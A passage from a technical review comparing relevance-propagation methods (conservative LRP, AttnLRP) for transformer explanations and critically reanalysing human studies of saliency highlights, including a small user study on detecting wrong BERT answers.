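The researchers did not run this test on conservative LRP, but one can work out that it would pass as long as the code detaches the queries and keys. Detaching them makes them constants, so the output of linear attention is a linear function of the values, whichever multiplication comes first. All the relevance then goes to the values, and the two networks get the same map. Detaching the attention weights instead wouldn't work for both networks, since one of them never computes any.

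The detach rules are still not invariant in general, because someone must choose which factor of a product to hold constant. For the product $2\cdot 3 = 6$, detaching the 2 gives all six units of relevance to the 3, and detaching the 3 gives them all to the 2. Equal splitting avoids this choice, but its result depends on how a longer product is bracketed.

In a standard attention head, the choice is conventional because the softmax output is clearly the weight and the value is clearly the content. The choice is less clear in Llama's feed-forward products, because no theorem determines which factor is the content. I think the objection to conservative LRP is strongest for these products, and AttnLRP's equal split produced a large part of its improvement there.

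### Leave-one-out comparisons

Leave-one-out scores a token by removing it and measuring how much the output falls:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

It depends only on what the model computes, so it is invariant to the implementation. It needs a separate run of the model for each token, so a single backward pass that gave similar scores would be useful.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tests this on BERT-base with film reviews from SST and IMDB. The researchers removed each token by preventing the model from attending to it, and calculated the correlation between these scores and each method's relevances. They also measured a removal gap like the one in the AttnLRP benchmarks:

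| | SST correlation | SST removal gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

Conservative LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are practically equal on IMDB. On the removal gap, each method does better on one of the two datasets. According to the paper's introduction, conservative LRP lags behind AttnLRP on measures of this kind, but the paper's IMDB figures show the opposite.

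The removal gap on SST also combines two results that favour different methods. Removing the most relevant tokens first lowers the score further with AttnLRP's order (to an average of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for conservative LRP). Removing the least relevant first keeps the score higher with conservative LRP's order (1.00, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP). So AttnLRP was better at finding the words that most affected the score, while conservative LRP was better at finding those that affected it least.

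To find which layers caused the difference, the researchers started with AttnLRP and bypassed the softmax in selected layers, which turns those layers' attention rule into the AH-rule. On SST, changing just one of BERT's 12 layers helped most around layers 6 and 10. When they changed layers cumulatively, starting from the first, the correlation rose steeply from layer 6. In early layers, AttnLRP's own rule can do better.

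They blame the softmax rule and suggest two reasons. The first is that softmax returns equal, nonzero weights when all the matching scores are equal, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that contributed nothing. This doesn't fit AttnLRP's formula, which gives no relevance to a matching score of zero. The second is that the rule relies on the slope of the softmax at one point, while removing a token is a large change. This reason is more convincing, and the query of 10 in the small attention head is an extreme example of the problem. But the bypass also changes the share of relevance that goes to the values from half to all, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

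#### What agreement with leave-one-out is worth

A map can be correct even if it has a low correlation with leave-one-out. If we remove token 2 from the small attention head, all the attention goes to token 1, and the output rises from 1.73 to 2. Leave-one-out therefore gives token 2 a score of −0.27, whereas the AH-rule gives it +0.27. Both scores are correct, because token 2 added 0.27 to the weighted sum but also took attention away from a token with a larger value.

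Leave-one-out also gives low scores to words that duplicate each other, such as "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier example. Such duplicates are probably common in long reviews and may explain why leave-one-out's removal gap on IMDB is less than half of conservative LRP's. A method that matched leave-one-out perfectly would therefore have done worse than conservative LRP on that measure.

The SST result still supports using conservative LRP rather than AttnLRP to guess from a map what would happen if a word were removed, but only on one model and one dataset. A correlation of 0.52 leaves plenty of room for wrong guesses, and for a 12-token sentence, removing each token in turn gives the actual answer in only 12 more runs.

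### Rules for skip connections

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose a repair for another part of the network. ResNet is a family of image classifiers built from blocks with skip connections. At the point where a block's output meets its skip connection, they divide the relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. With $h_s$ for the value from the skip connection and $h_m$ for the value from the block:

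$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

They also tried giving half to each, and chose the proportional version after preliminary experiments.

If two terms, 5 and −4, are added and their sum has a relevance of 1, the basic LRP rule assigns them relevances of 5 and −4. The proportional split assigns them 0.56 and 0.44. Both conserve the total. Like the rescaling by Chefer and colleagues, the proportional split is more stable than the basic rule, but it gives the −4 positive relevance even though that term reduced the sum.

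A transformer doesn't need this repair to conserve relevance. An addition is linear, so the version of conservative LRP that uses `detach` already divides relevance at a skip connection by the basic rule, without losing any. Otsuki and colleagues write that earlier work on transformers ignored skip connections, which is true only in the sense that it had no special rule for them. A transformer might still need the repair for stability if large terms cancel, but Otsuki and colleagues tested only image networks.

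They report better scores than the baselines on tests that insert and delete pixels. To make the final maps, they also sort the relevance scores into eight levels, because the unprocessed maps concentrated too much on irrelevant regions. The displayed values then no longer have to sum to the output, so the conservation in the title applies only to the propagation.

### Relevance for positions and newer architectures

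*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods ignore positional encodings, which carry the information about word order. It instead treats each input as a token together with its position.

For models like BERT, their rule is the basic LRP rule for addition, so conservative LRP on the combined word and position vector already includes this relevance.

Llama's rotary encodings need a new rule because position enters only as a rotation of the queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues take the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to a token's rotated query and key and give half of each to the token's position. Conservative LRP can't use this rule because it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Omitting rotary positions doesn't violate conservation, but it means conservative LRP can't show that a prediction depended on word order.

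With this addition, AttnLRP's results on Llama 2 improved modestly. In a pruning test on IMDB, the activation score rose from 0.777 to 0.790 and the squared error fell from 6.55 to 6.33. On Llama 3, which had no extra training for the task, the activation score rose from 0.354 to 0.368 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.561 for predicting the next word. The paper claims an improvement on every measure, but in its results for a smaller Llama model, the pruning error rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.08.

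Positions may not be responsible for the gain. Bakish and colleagues keep a separate positional score for each layer and add up only the positive parts. When they left this out, the pruning results on Llama 2 were worse than plain AttnLRP's (0.758 and 7.16). AttnLRP might therefore benefit from adding up its scores differently, even without a positional rule.

Most surprisingly, Bakish and colleagues found that positional relevance alone did almost as well as AttnLRP. The relevance of a rotated query or key depends on the word it came from as well as its position, so these scores partly measure how much each token took part in directing attention. The result therefore doesn't show that word order matters as much as the words. I think it is indirect evidence that queries and keys contain useful information about which tokens matter, which counts against the AH-rule. They did not include conservative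 LRP in their comparison.

Their final map has no negative scores, and its scores don't add up to the output. It can rank tokens, but it can't show that a word counted against an answer.

The detach technique is also used outside transformers. Arras and colleagues cite a 2024 extension of LRP that applies it to state space models, which process text step by step without attention. They suggest using their subject-verb test to compare methods on such models.

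### Which rule to use

Conservative LRP, with the identity rule for activations, is the right choice when a map's values must add up to the output score. Its rules ensure that they do, apart from the share that goes to biases. AttnLRP breaks this property at every softmax.

AttnLRP is the better choice for studying queries and keys, because conservative LRP gives them no relevance, but it isn't necessary for studying neurons elsewhere. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated AttnLRP on a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They found a neuron associated with cold places and turned it off, and they amplified another associated with sweets. The model then wrote about a candy store instead. Both neurons were in feed-forward blocks, where conservative LRP also assigns relevance.

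The evidence fairly clearly favours AttnLRP for ranking the tokens of a Llama-type model. It performed much better on both the token-removal and subject-verb tests. The two studies share two researchers and an institute, so an independent replication would be useful. Someone who needs conservation on such a model can keep the AH-rule and halve the relevance at the feed-forward products, but that combination still needs testing.

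On BERT, AttnLRP did better on the subject-verb test, but conservative LRP was closer to leave-one-out on SST and had the larger removal gap on IMDB. The only evidence for GPT-2 is the subject-verb test, where conservative LRP did better. The differences between model families are still unexplained, so it would be risky to assume that either result carries over to a new model. For vision transformers, the γ-rule matters more than the choice between the two methods.

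Computing both maps takes only one more forward and backward pass. When the maps differ on a word, the cause may be the word's effect on the attention weights, which only AttnLRP is designed to include. Changing that word and running the model again will show whether the output depends on it.

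## Turning scores into highlights that people read

A relevance map starts as one score per token. Before people read it, someone has to combine the token scores into word scores, decide which words to mark and choose the colours. Pafla and colleagues did this with conservative LRP maps for their user study, and the maps their participants saw were no longer conservative.

### From BERT's scores to 15 words

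Pafla and colleagues explained the answers of a BERT model with about 335 million parameters, trained on the SQuAD 1.1 question collection. Every answer there is a piece of the passage, so the model answers by choosing a start token and an end token. In its wrong answer about Genghis Khan, "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", the start and end tokens were "founder" and "dynasty".

Pafla and colleagues computed a map for each of the two remaining scores, start and end, and averaged them, so participants saw only one map. Averaging preserves conservation, because the averaged relevances add up to the average of the two scores. But the averaged map doesn't show how much a word contributed to each score. A word with a relevance of 1.5 for the start and −0.5 for the end gets 0.5, and so does a word with 0.5 for both.

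The maps explain the tokens that BERT chose, even when its answer was wrong. Ali and colleagues had explained the correct labels in their tests, but Pafla and colleagues think that doing so biases an evaluation.

They then merged word pieces into words, citing a scheme from Ding and Koehn's *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021). That scheme combines the dimensions of an embedding into one score, so it doesn't determine whether to add or average the scores of a word's pieces, and only adding preserves the total.

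Punctuation marks are tokens and can also receive relevance. Pafla and colleagues averaged each mark's score with the nearest word's score. If a comma has 0.9 and the word beside it has 0.1, the word ends up with 0.5, and a reader can't tell that nearly all of it came from the comma. If the comma gets no highlight, half of the pair's relevance is missing from the display.

The last step, which marked only the 15 highest-scoring words in each passage of 125 to 175 words, removed the most. Those words make up about a tenth of the text. Suppose the average of the two output scores is 6. The relevances of the 15 marked words add up to 7, the other supporting words add 2, and the words that counted against the answer subtract 3. The complete map sums to 6, but the visible part sums to 7. In another map, the visible part might sum to 4. BERT's input includes the question as well as the passage,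 but the example map marks only the passage, so it leaves out any relevance assigned to the question's words.

A fixed number of highlights also makes different maps look alike. If there are always 15 highlights and two words hold nearly all the relevance, the other 13 highlights mean very little. If the relevance is spread over 80 words, 15 highlights make it look more concentrated than it is. One alternative is to mark words until they account for, say, 80% of the positive relevance, and to print the remainder below the text.

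Pafla and colleagues used the cut-off because highlights in the complete maps looked scattered all over the passage, and they hoped a shorter selection would look more "human-like". Looking less scattered or more human-like can make a map more readable and plausible, but it doesn't make the map more faithful.

### Sign and colour

Choosing a cut-off also means deciding what to do with negative scores. Ranking words by signed value drops most or all of the words that counted against the answer. Ranking them by absolute size keeps the strongest of these, but they need their own colour or they will look like support for the answer. Ali and colleagues used red and blue, and Ding and Koehn used tints of green and yellow. The negative words may be the most useful ones to someone checking an answer, because they can lead to evidence for a different answer.

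Scaling each map's colours separately hides how strong its scores are compared with those in other maps. A single scale for the whole collection makes colours comparable between maps, but one extreme score then makes everything else pale. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) uses a single scale, dividing every score by 0.405, the largest in its data.

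### Comparing the maps with human highlights

Pafla and colleagues recruited 40 participants online to find out which words people would mark, and gave each of them four SQuAD questions. After answering a question, participants were randomly asked either to explain their answer in writing or to highlight the parts of the passage that explained it. This produced 74 highlight maps. Participants marked 14.57 words on average, which is why the cut-off was 15. The standard deviation was 11.61, though, so many people marked far fewer or far more.

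Comparing such a map with a machine's is harder than it looks, because most words in a passage are unmarked. In a passage of 150 words, suppose a person marks 15 words and a machine marks 15 entirely different ones. They still agree that the other 120 are unimportant, which would count as 80% agreement. Pafla and colleagues therefore looked only at the words that the person had marked. With $H$ for those words and $y_i$ for the machine's score for word $i$, their measure is

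$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\big(1 - |1 - y_i|\big)$$

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, each term is $y_i$, so the overlap is the machine's average score on the words the person marked.

| | Conservative LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Person and BERT both right or both wrong | 21.55% | 23.68% |
| One right, the other wrong | 15.86% | 20.82% |

So 21.55% means that the words people marked had an average machine score of about 0.22, not that about a fifth of the marked words were the same. This figure depends on the scale used for the scores, and it doesn't fall when a map marks too many words. A map that gives every word a score of 1 would reach 100%. A fairer test would subtract the average score of the words that the person left unmarked. If that average were also 0.22, the map would show no agreement with the person.

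The same flaw affects which of the two methods ranks higher. Integrated Gradients has the higher overlap when all scores count, but conservative LRP does when only the highest 15 or so count. Integrated Gradients must therefore get more of its overlap from lower-scoring words, where a measure that ignores false alarms is least informative. The top-15 comparison is more relevant to a display that shows 15 words, but it is based on only 74 human maps.

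All of these figures measure plausibility. The participants highlighted reasons for their own answers without knowing how BERT reached its answers, so a low overlap doesn't mean that a map is unfaithful.

The lower overlap in the bottom row is an example. If a person answers correctly and BERT doesn't, a faithful map should mark the words that misled BERT, which will often differ from the person's. Ding and Koehn account for this in their test of plausibility, which checks whether a map highlights the noun that matches a predicted verb. When the model chooses the wrong form of the verb, the map passes only if a noun of the wrong number gets the highest score. They also point out that a prediction can have several good reasons. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes the next verb plural, and "polling station" makes it likely to be "vote".

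Plausible highlights are easy to mistake for good ones. Pafla and colleagues noticed that, before their study, they had judged machine maps by whether the highlights matched the words they would have chosen.

### What readers take from a highlight

Readers may misread scores even if a display preserves them exactly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so the ratings should have depended only on the shade. A statistical model then separated the effect of the shade from other influences, including some people's tendency to rate everything highly.

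The shade had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But among words with the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to longer words having larger coloured boxes.

Participants also compared shades within a sentence. One participant saw four levels of shading and gave a word a 3 because they judged its shade to be the third darkest. A word's rating can therefore fall when its neighbours are darker, even if its own score stays the same. Some participants treated very pale shading as no shading, which is a problem for any map with many small scores.

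Participants' own opinions also affected their ratings. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, and one participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. A display that never marks punctuation would avoid this reaction, but it would also hide correct and surprising information from the reader if the model did use the full stop.

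Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who rated sentences for a supposed fact-checking model, and with 60 people who saw real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. Jacovi and colleagues then ran two more versions with 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in each version:

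| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in which sentences appeared | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
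| Position of the word in its sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length is the only distortion that appears every time, so anyone who colours words should expect it. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in German, so it is much less of a concern. The order effect is a drift in ratings as people worked through the sentences. In the first study ratings rose throughout, so how a person reads their first few maps may not predict how they read later ones.

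The size of these effects is harder to state because Schuff and colleagues present most of them as curves. In the first study, the test statistic was 729 for the shade and 4.2 for word length. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence more than the size of an effect, but the curves also show that the shade affected ratings much more than anything else did.

In the German study, a capital first letter raised the rating by about a quarter of a point, and writing the whole word in capitals raised it by slightly more than one point, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 7. These are rough conversions from the model's internal scale, where the effects were 0.41 and 1.91 units and one rating point is about 1.7 units wide. The larger estimate is very uncertain.

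### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues designed their versions to test whether the highlight on one word changes how people interpret the next word. In "New York", for example, a dark highlight on "New" might make "York" look more important, because readers treat the two words as a unit.

With random scores, a dark neighbour made a word look more important when the neighbour was on the left and belonged to the same phrase. Jacovi and colleagues call this assimilation, and it appeared only for words with a medium shade. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word look less important, which they call contrast.

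The evidence for this exact pattern is weak. Of the four combinations of side and phrase, only unrelated neighbours on the left gave a clear result (p = 0.002). Two others were barely significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049), and the fourth was not. With SHAP scores, neither kind of left neighbour had a significant effect, but right neighbours from the same phrase did, producing assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium ones. We can reasonably conclude that neighbours can matter, but we can't predict the direction of their effect in a particular map.

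Jacovi and colleagues did not test a correction, but they question whether maps should score single words. Conservative LRP can score phrases instead. Its relevances are shares of one total, so the relevance of "New York" is the sum of the relevances of "New" and "York", and a display could colour the phrase as one block. This would remove the boundary inside the phrase, but the longer block may look more important.

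### Corrected colours and bars

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in the study with Integrated Gradients. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

The colour correction uses the statistical model from the first study. For each word, the model predicts how important the shade will look on that word and how important the same shade would look in a fixed reference context. The program makes the shade paler if the word will look too important and darker if it won't look important enough. Since changing one word's shade affects how the others look by comparison, the program goes through the sentence repeatedly. In the printed examples, this removes between 76% and 100% of the predicted distortion.

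The correction helped real readers less. It replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was about as strong. Ratings no longer drifted during the experiment, but the drift was not significant with ordinary colours in that study either, so there may have been little to correct. Corrected colours also raised ratings overall, by about 0.7 points on the same rough conversion. These colours are no longer proportional to relevance, so readers can't use them to compare shares of the output.

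Bars worked better against the word-length effect, which disappeared. Each word gets a bar of the same width in a separate area, so a long word takes up no more of the chart than a short one. The bottom of the chart is fixed at 0 and the top at 1. Schuff and colleagues had expected these fixed end points to remove the effect of a word's rank in the sentence, but that effect remained, as did most of the other distortions.

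Readers may dislike bars, however. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each, with highlights based on a model's attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of background colour at 2.58 out of 5 and of bars at 1.75. Bars also had the highest frustration score, 49.4, compared with 30.3 for background colour and 27.8 for plain text. Each word had a horizontal bar under it, with the bar's length showing the weight, so the result may not apply to the chart that Schuff and colleagues used. The sample of five people is also very small.

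No form of highlighting did well in that study. The experts rated them all far below the model's stated probability, which scored above 4 out of 5. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. A few found it useful for reading quickly, and several suggested combining a written explanation with a small number of highlights.

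Ordinary background colour is still a common choice. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a text-exploration tool that shades words in yellow without correcting for word length. Users can switch the highlighting off for close reading. Another simple option for a relevance map is to keep the colours and show the exact relevance when the reader points at a word. The size of the displayed number doesn't depend on the word's length, but none of these studies tested whether readers would use it.

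## The user study that tested conservative LRP

Pafla and colleagues tested whether conservative LRP maps help people notice when a language model has given a wrong answer. Participants who saw the maps judged 72.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 79.2% for participants who saw no map. Each of these two groups had only 15 people, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What the participants did

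Pafla and colleagues recruited 136 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They discarded the data of another 26, who failed attention or comprehension checks. The participants were 18 to 61 years old and spoke fluent English. The median session lasted 22 minutes and paid £6.68 an hour, with a £0.50 bonus for anyone who judged all eight answers correctly.

Each of the eight questions came with a short passage, an answer and, in most conditions, an explanation of that answer. Participants decided whether the answer was correct. If they chose "No", they were also asked for the correct answer, so rejecting an answer took more effort than accepting it. Only the yes-or-no decision counted towards their score, so a participant who guessed would get about half of the questions right. Participants didn't find out during the study whether their decisions were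 right.

Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong, but Pafla and colleagues did not tell participants this. They also presented every answer and explanation as AI-generated, although some came from people in an earlier part of the study. They did this so that ratings would depend on the material and not on who or what participants thought had produced it, and they told participants the truth afterwards.

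Each participant saw only one of nine conditions. Five of these used the same eight questions and tested highlighting:

- **Conservative LRP:** the 15 words with the highest scores in BERT's map, chosen as the previous section describes.
- **Integrated Gradients:** the top 15 words according to that method.
- **Human highlights:** the words that an earlier participant had marked to explain their own answer.
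- **Answer only:** just the answer, highlighted where it appears in the passage.
- **No map:** the question, passage and answer alone.

The answer-only condition is a control. If a map helps only because it shows readers where the answer is, highlighting the answer alone should help just as much.

The other four conditions used a different set of eight questions and tested written explanations. Participants saw an explanation written by a person, one written by ChatGPT, a sentence taken from the passage, or no explanation. Pafla and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

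#### How they chose the wrong answers

Pafla and colleagues started from 364 questions on which BERT's answer shared no words with the accepted answers, and checked by hand that the questions were suitable. The human-highlights condition required highlights from people who had also answered incorrectly, so the four wrong answers came from questions that had misled at least one earlier participant as well as BERT. These answers were therefore probably harder to catch than a typical BERT mistake.

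This also complicates comparisons with the human highlights. In that condition, the page showed the earlier participant's answer instead of BERT's, and two wrong answers to the same question can differ. A difference in results between human highlights and conservative LRP could therefore come from the answers rather than the highlights. The comparisons with Integrated Gradients, answer-only and no map don't have this problem.

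### How many answers they judged correctly

| Condition | People | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 15 | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 15 | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| Human highlights | 16 | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 15 | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |
| No map | 15 | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |

Pafla and colleagues predicted that human highlights would do best, followed by the two machine methods and then the answer-only control. The results didn't follow this order. Participants made one more correct judgement with conservative LRP than with just the answer highlighted, and eight fewer than with nothing shown.

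A chi-squared test found no significant difference between the five conditions (χ²(4) = 5.08, p = .28). If the conditions were all equally good, differences at least this large would turn up about 28% of the time. The test treats all 608 judgements as independent, though each person made eight of them. Allowing for similarity between one person's judgements would increase the p-value, so the result would still not be significant.

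The text conditions gave similar results. Participants judged 92 of 120 answers correctly with explanations written by people, 81 with ChatGPT's, 81 with extracted sentences and 87 with no explanation (χ²(3) = 3.43, p = .33). These numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the second set of questions seems to have been slightly harder.

Pafla and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that people without explanations performed better than those with conservative LRP, human highlights or ChatGPT explanations. That is true of the counts, but the statistical tests give no reason to expect the same order in a new group of people. One of their recommendations to designers, "Do not call saliency maps explanations", relies partly on this order. A better argument for the recommendation is the first section's objection that a map doesn't show how the model used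 the highlighted words.

### How people rated the maps

After each question, participants rated the explanation's quality and its helpfulness in judging the answer, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their mental effort and their confidence. After the last question, they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the AI and their satisfaction with the explanations.

Participants rated conservative LRP as less helpful than human highlights (t = 4.48, p < .001) and less helpful than highlighting only the answer (t = 3.63, p < .01). Integrated Gradients did even worse in both comparisons (t = 6.85 and 5.97). Its average rating was 1.2 points below that of human highlights, although participants using it made the most correct judgements.

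The t-values for conservative LRP overstate the evidence. The comparison with human highlights has 230 degrees of freedom, which reflects how many independent observations the test had. But these two conditions had only 31 people in total, so the test must have treated each rating as coming from a different person. Because some people rate more generously than others, eight ratings from one person carry less information than one rating from each of eight people.

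A standard correction is the design effect, which shows how much the repeated answers increase the variance of an average:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With eight answers and a correlation of 0.3, $D$ is 3.1, and t-values are divided by its square root, 1.76. The two t-values for conservative LRP fall to 2.5 and 2.1. With six possible pairs among the four highlighting conditions, a t-value would need to be about 2.8 to count as significant, so neither result would be significant. If the correlation were 0.1, the t-values would be 3.4 and 2.8, and the comparison with answer-only would be borderline.

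Pafla and colleagues don't report this correlation, but they used a mixed model, which allows for repeated answers, and found that helpfulness differed between the highlighting conditions (p < .01). We can therefore be fairly confident that people found some highlights more helpful than others, but less confident about the specific results for conservative LRP.

Quality, mental effort, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly overall between the highlighting conditions. Each person rated trust and satisfaction only once, so comparing two conditions on either measure relies on about 30 scores. Such a comparison would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which are very large.

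Participants took significantly longer only with Integrated Gradients, compared with both human highlights (t = −4.48) and answer-only (t = −3.29). The analysis of time covered only the four highlighting conditions, so it didn't test whether conservative LRP slows people down compared with having no map.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Participants' scores depended far more on whether the AI's answer was right than on the type of explanation. Across the nine conditions, participants correctly judged 515 of the AI's 544 right answers (95%) but only 283 of its 544 wrong ones (52%).

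The participants weren't simply guessing, although the second figure is close to what guessing would produce. If they had been, they would also have rejected half of the right answers, but they rejected only 5%. They could tell right from wrong to some extent but leaned towards accepting, and they accepted 71% of all answers when only half were right.

Some plausible reasons for this are unrelated to explanations. Rejecting an answer meant typing another one, and the questions were already difficult for people. Participants also had no reason to expect the AI to be wrong half the time.

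The two groups without explanations show the same tendency. They made 58 mistakes in 240 judgements. If they rejected right answers at the average rate of 5%, about 52 of those mistakes were wrong answers they accepted, or 43% of the wrong answers they saw. Much of the over-reliance in the study therefore probably came from seeing an AI's answer, with or without an explanation.

To find out whether the maps made this worse, we would need each condition's scores separately for right and wrong answers. Pafla and colleagues don't report these, but we can estimate them roughly. If the conservative LRP group and the no-map group both rejected 5% of the right answers, then the LRP group accepted about 30 of its 60 wrong answers and the no-map group about 22 of 60.

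On wrong answers, the gap would then be about 13 points, twice the gap in the overall scores. The overall gap is smaller because it includes the right answers, which nearly everyone is assumed to judge correctly with or without a map. With 60 judgements in each group, a rough 95% interval for the 13-point gap runs from −4 to +31, so even this larger gap could be chance. The estimate also depends entirely on the assumption about the right answers.

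### What the study could detect

The overall difference between conservative LRP and no map is −6.7 points. Treating all judgements as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

$$-0.067 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.725\cdot 0.275}{120}+\frac{0.792\cdot 0.208}{120}} = -0.067 \pm 0.108$$

or about −17 to +4 points. The interval gets wider if we allow for repeated answers. With a within-person correlation of 0.1, which is an assumption, the design effect is 1.7 and the interval runs from about −21 to +7 points. The data are therefore compatible with maps that do serious damage, maps that help a little and maps that make no difference.

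We can also ask how many people it would take to detect a true difference of 6.7 points. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of independent judgements per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.725$ and $p_2 = 0.792$, this gives about 640 judgements. Multiplying by 1.7 and dividing by eight answers per person gives about 137 people per condition, roughly as many as took part in the entire study.

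| Correlation between one person's answers | People needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 137 |
| 0.3 | 249 |

These figures may be somewhat too high. The formula treats all eight questions as equally difficult, but nearly everyone judged the right answers correctly, so real scores vary less than the formula implies. The number of participants needed could be about a quarter lower, which would still be several times the 15 people in the conservative LRP condition.

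With 15 people per condition and a correlation of 0.1, the study had about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of 6.7 points. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if conservative LRP had lowered the share of correct judgements from 79% to about 58% or raised it to about 95%, and few people would expect highlighting 15 words to change it that much.

Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to find such differences or rule them out. They cite *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) as reporting that adding an explanation to an AI's advice changed performance by as little as 0.07 standard deviations. If that refers to the spread of people's total scores, a study would need about 3,200 people per condition to detect the effect.

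Showing that maps make no important difference also takes a large sample, so a non-significant result from 15 people is not enough. Suppose a company would accept any change smaller than 5 points. If the true difference is zero and the correlation is again 0.1, the company would need about 240 people per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the change is within that limit.

#### More people would not be enough

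All the results on highlighting come from the same eight questions, only four of which had wrong answers. A particularly misleading map for one of those four could explain much of the difference. If more people judged the same questions, the result would be precise for those questions, but we would still learn little about others, so a larger study should draw its questions from a bigger pool.

The condition also tested one particular display, which showed only 15 words. Pafla and colleagues applied Ali and colleagues' code to a question-answering version of BERT, although the code was written for film-review classifiers and had no rule for activation functions. Pafla and colleagues don't report whether the relevances added up to the output scores, or whether removing the highlighted words changed the answers. A poor result could therefore come from the method, an error in the code, or the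 display.

### Did helpful explanations cause over-reliance?

Among the 106 people who saw some kind of explanation, those who trusted the AI more tended to make fewer correct judgements (r = −0.38), which is the result Pafla and colleagues emphasise most. Those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26) or more satisfying (r = −0.25) also tended to make fewer correct judgements.

The researchers suggest that good explanations encourage over-reliance. A credible-looking explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, whereas a poor-looking one can expose the mistake. They call this the dilemma of AI errors. On this account, Integrated Gradients had the highest score because its maps were so unhelpful that people checked the answers more carefully.

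This is plausible, but the correlations don't show it. Participants reported their trust after judging all eight answers. Those who noticed all four wrong answers had seen the AI fail half the time and had good reason not to trust it, while those who missed them thought it was nearly always right. Good performance could therefore have caused low trust. People who read the passages closely may also both find more mistakes and be harder to impress.

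The study also made distrust unusually profitable by including so many wrong answers. Imagine a trusting person who accepts 99% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and a wary person who accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Their scores depend on how often the AI is right:

| AI's accuracy | Trusting person's score | Wary person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% | 89% |

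With a highly accurate AI, the same two people would produce a positive correlation between trust and performance. The value of −0.38 therefore can't be carried over to a product in which most answers are right. (A company might still prefer the wary person if accepting a wrong answer is much more costly than rejecting a right one.)

Trust accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores, the square of the 0.38 correlation between them. That correlation also combines seven kinds of explanation. Only 15 of the 106 people saw conservative LRP maps, while 45 saw written explanations for a different set of questions.

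The results for conservative LRP fit poorly with the idea that unhelpful maps made people more careful. If they had, conservative LRP should have led to better judgements than human highlights, which participants rated as more helpful. But the shares of correct judgements were almost the same, at 72.5% with conservative LRP and 71.9% with human highlights. The results for Integrated Gradients fit better, since its users took longer and scored highest. But they got only two more judgements right than people without a map, so any extra care mostly made up for any harm the map did to their judgements.

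A proper test of the account would vary the quality of the explanation separately from the correctness of the answer. Pafla and colleagues always paired an answer with an explanation that supported it, so a wrong answer never appeared with a map pointing to the right one. They recommend that future studies include such combinations.

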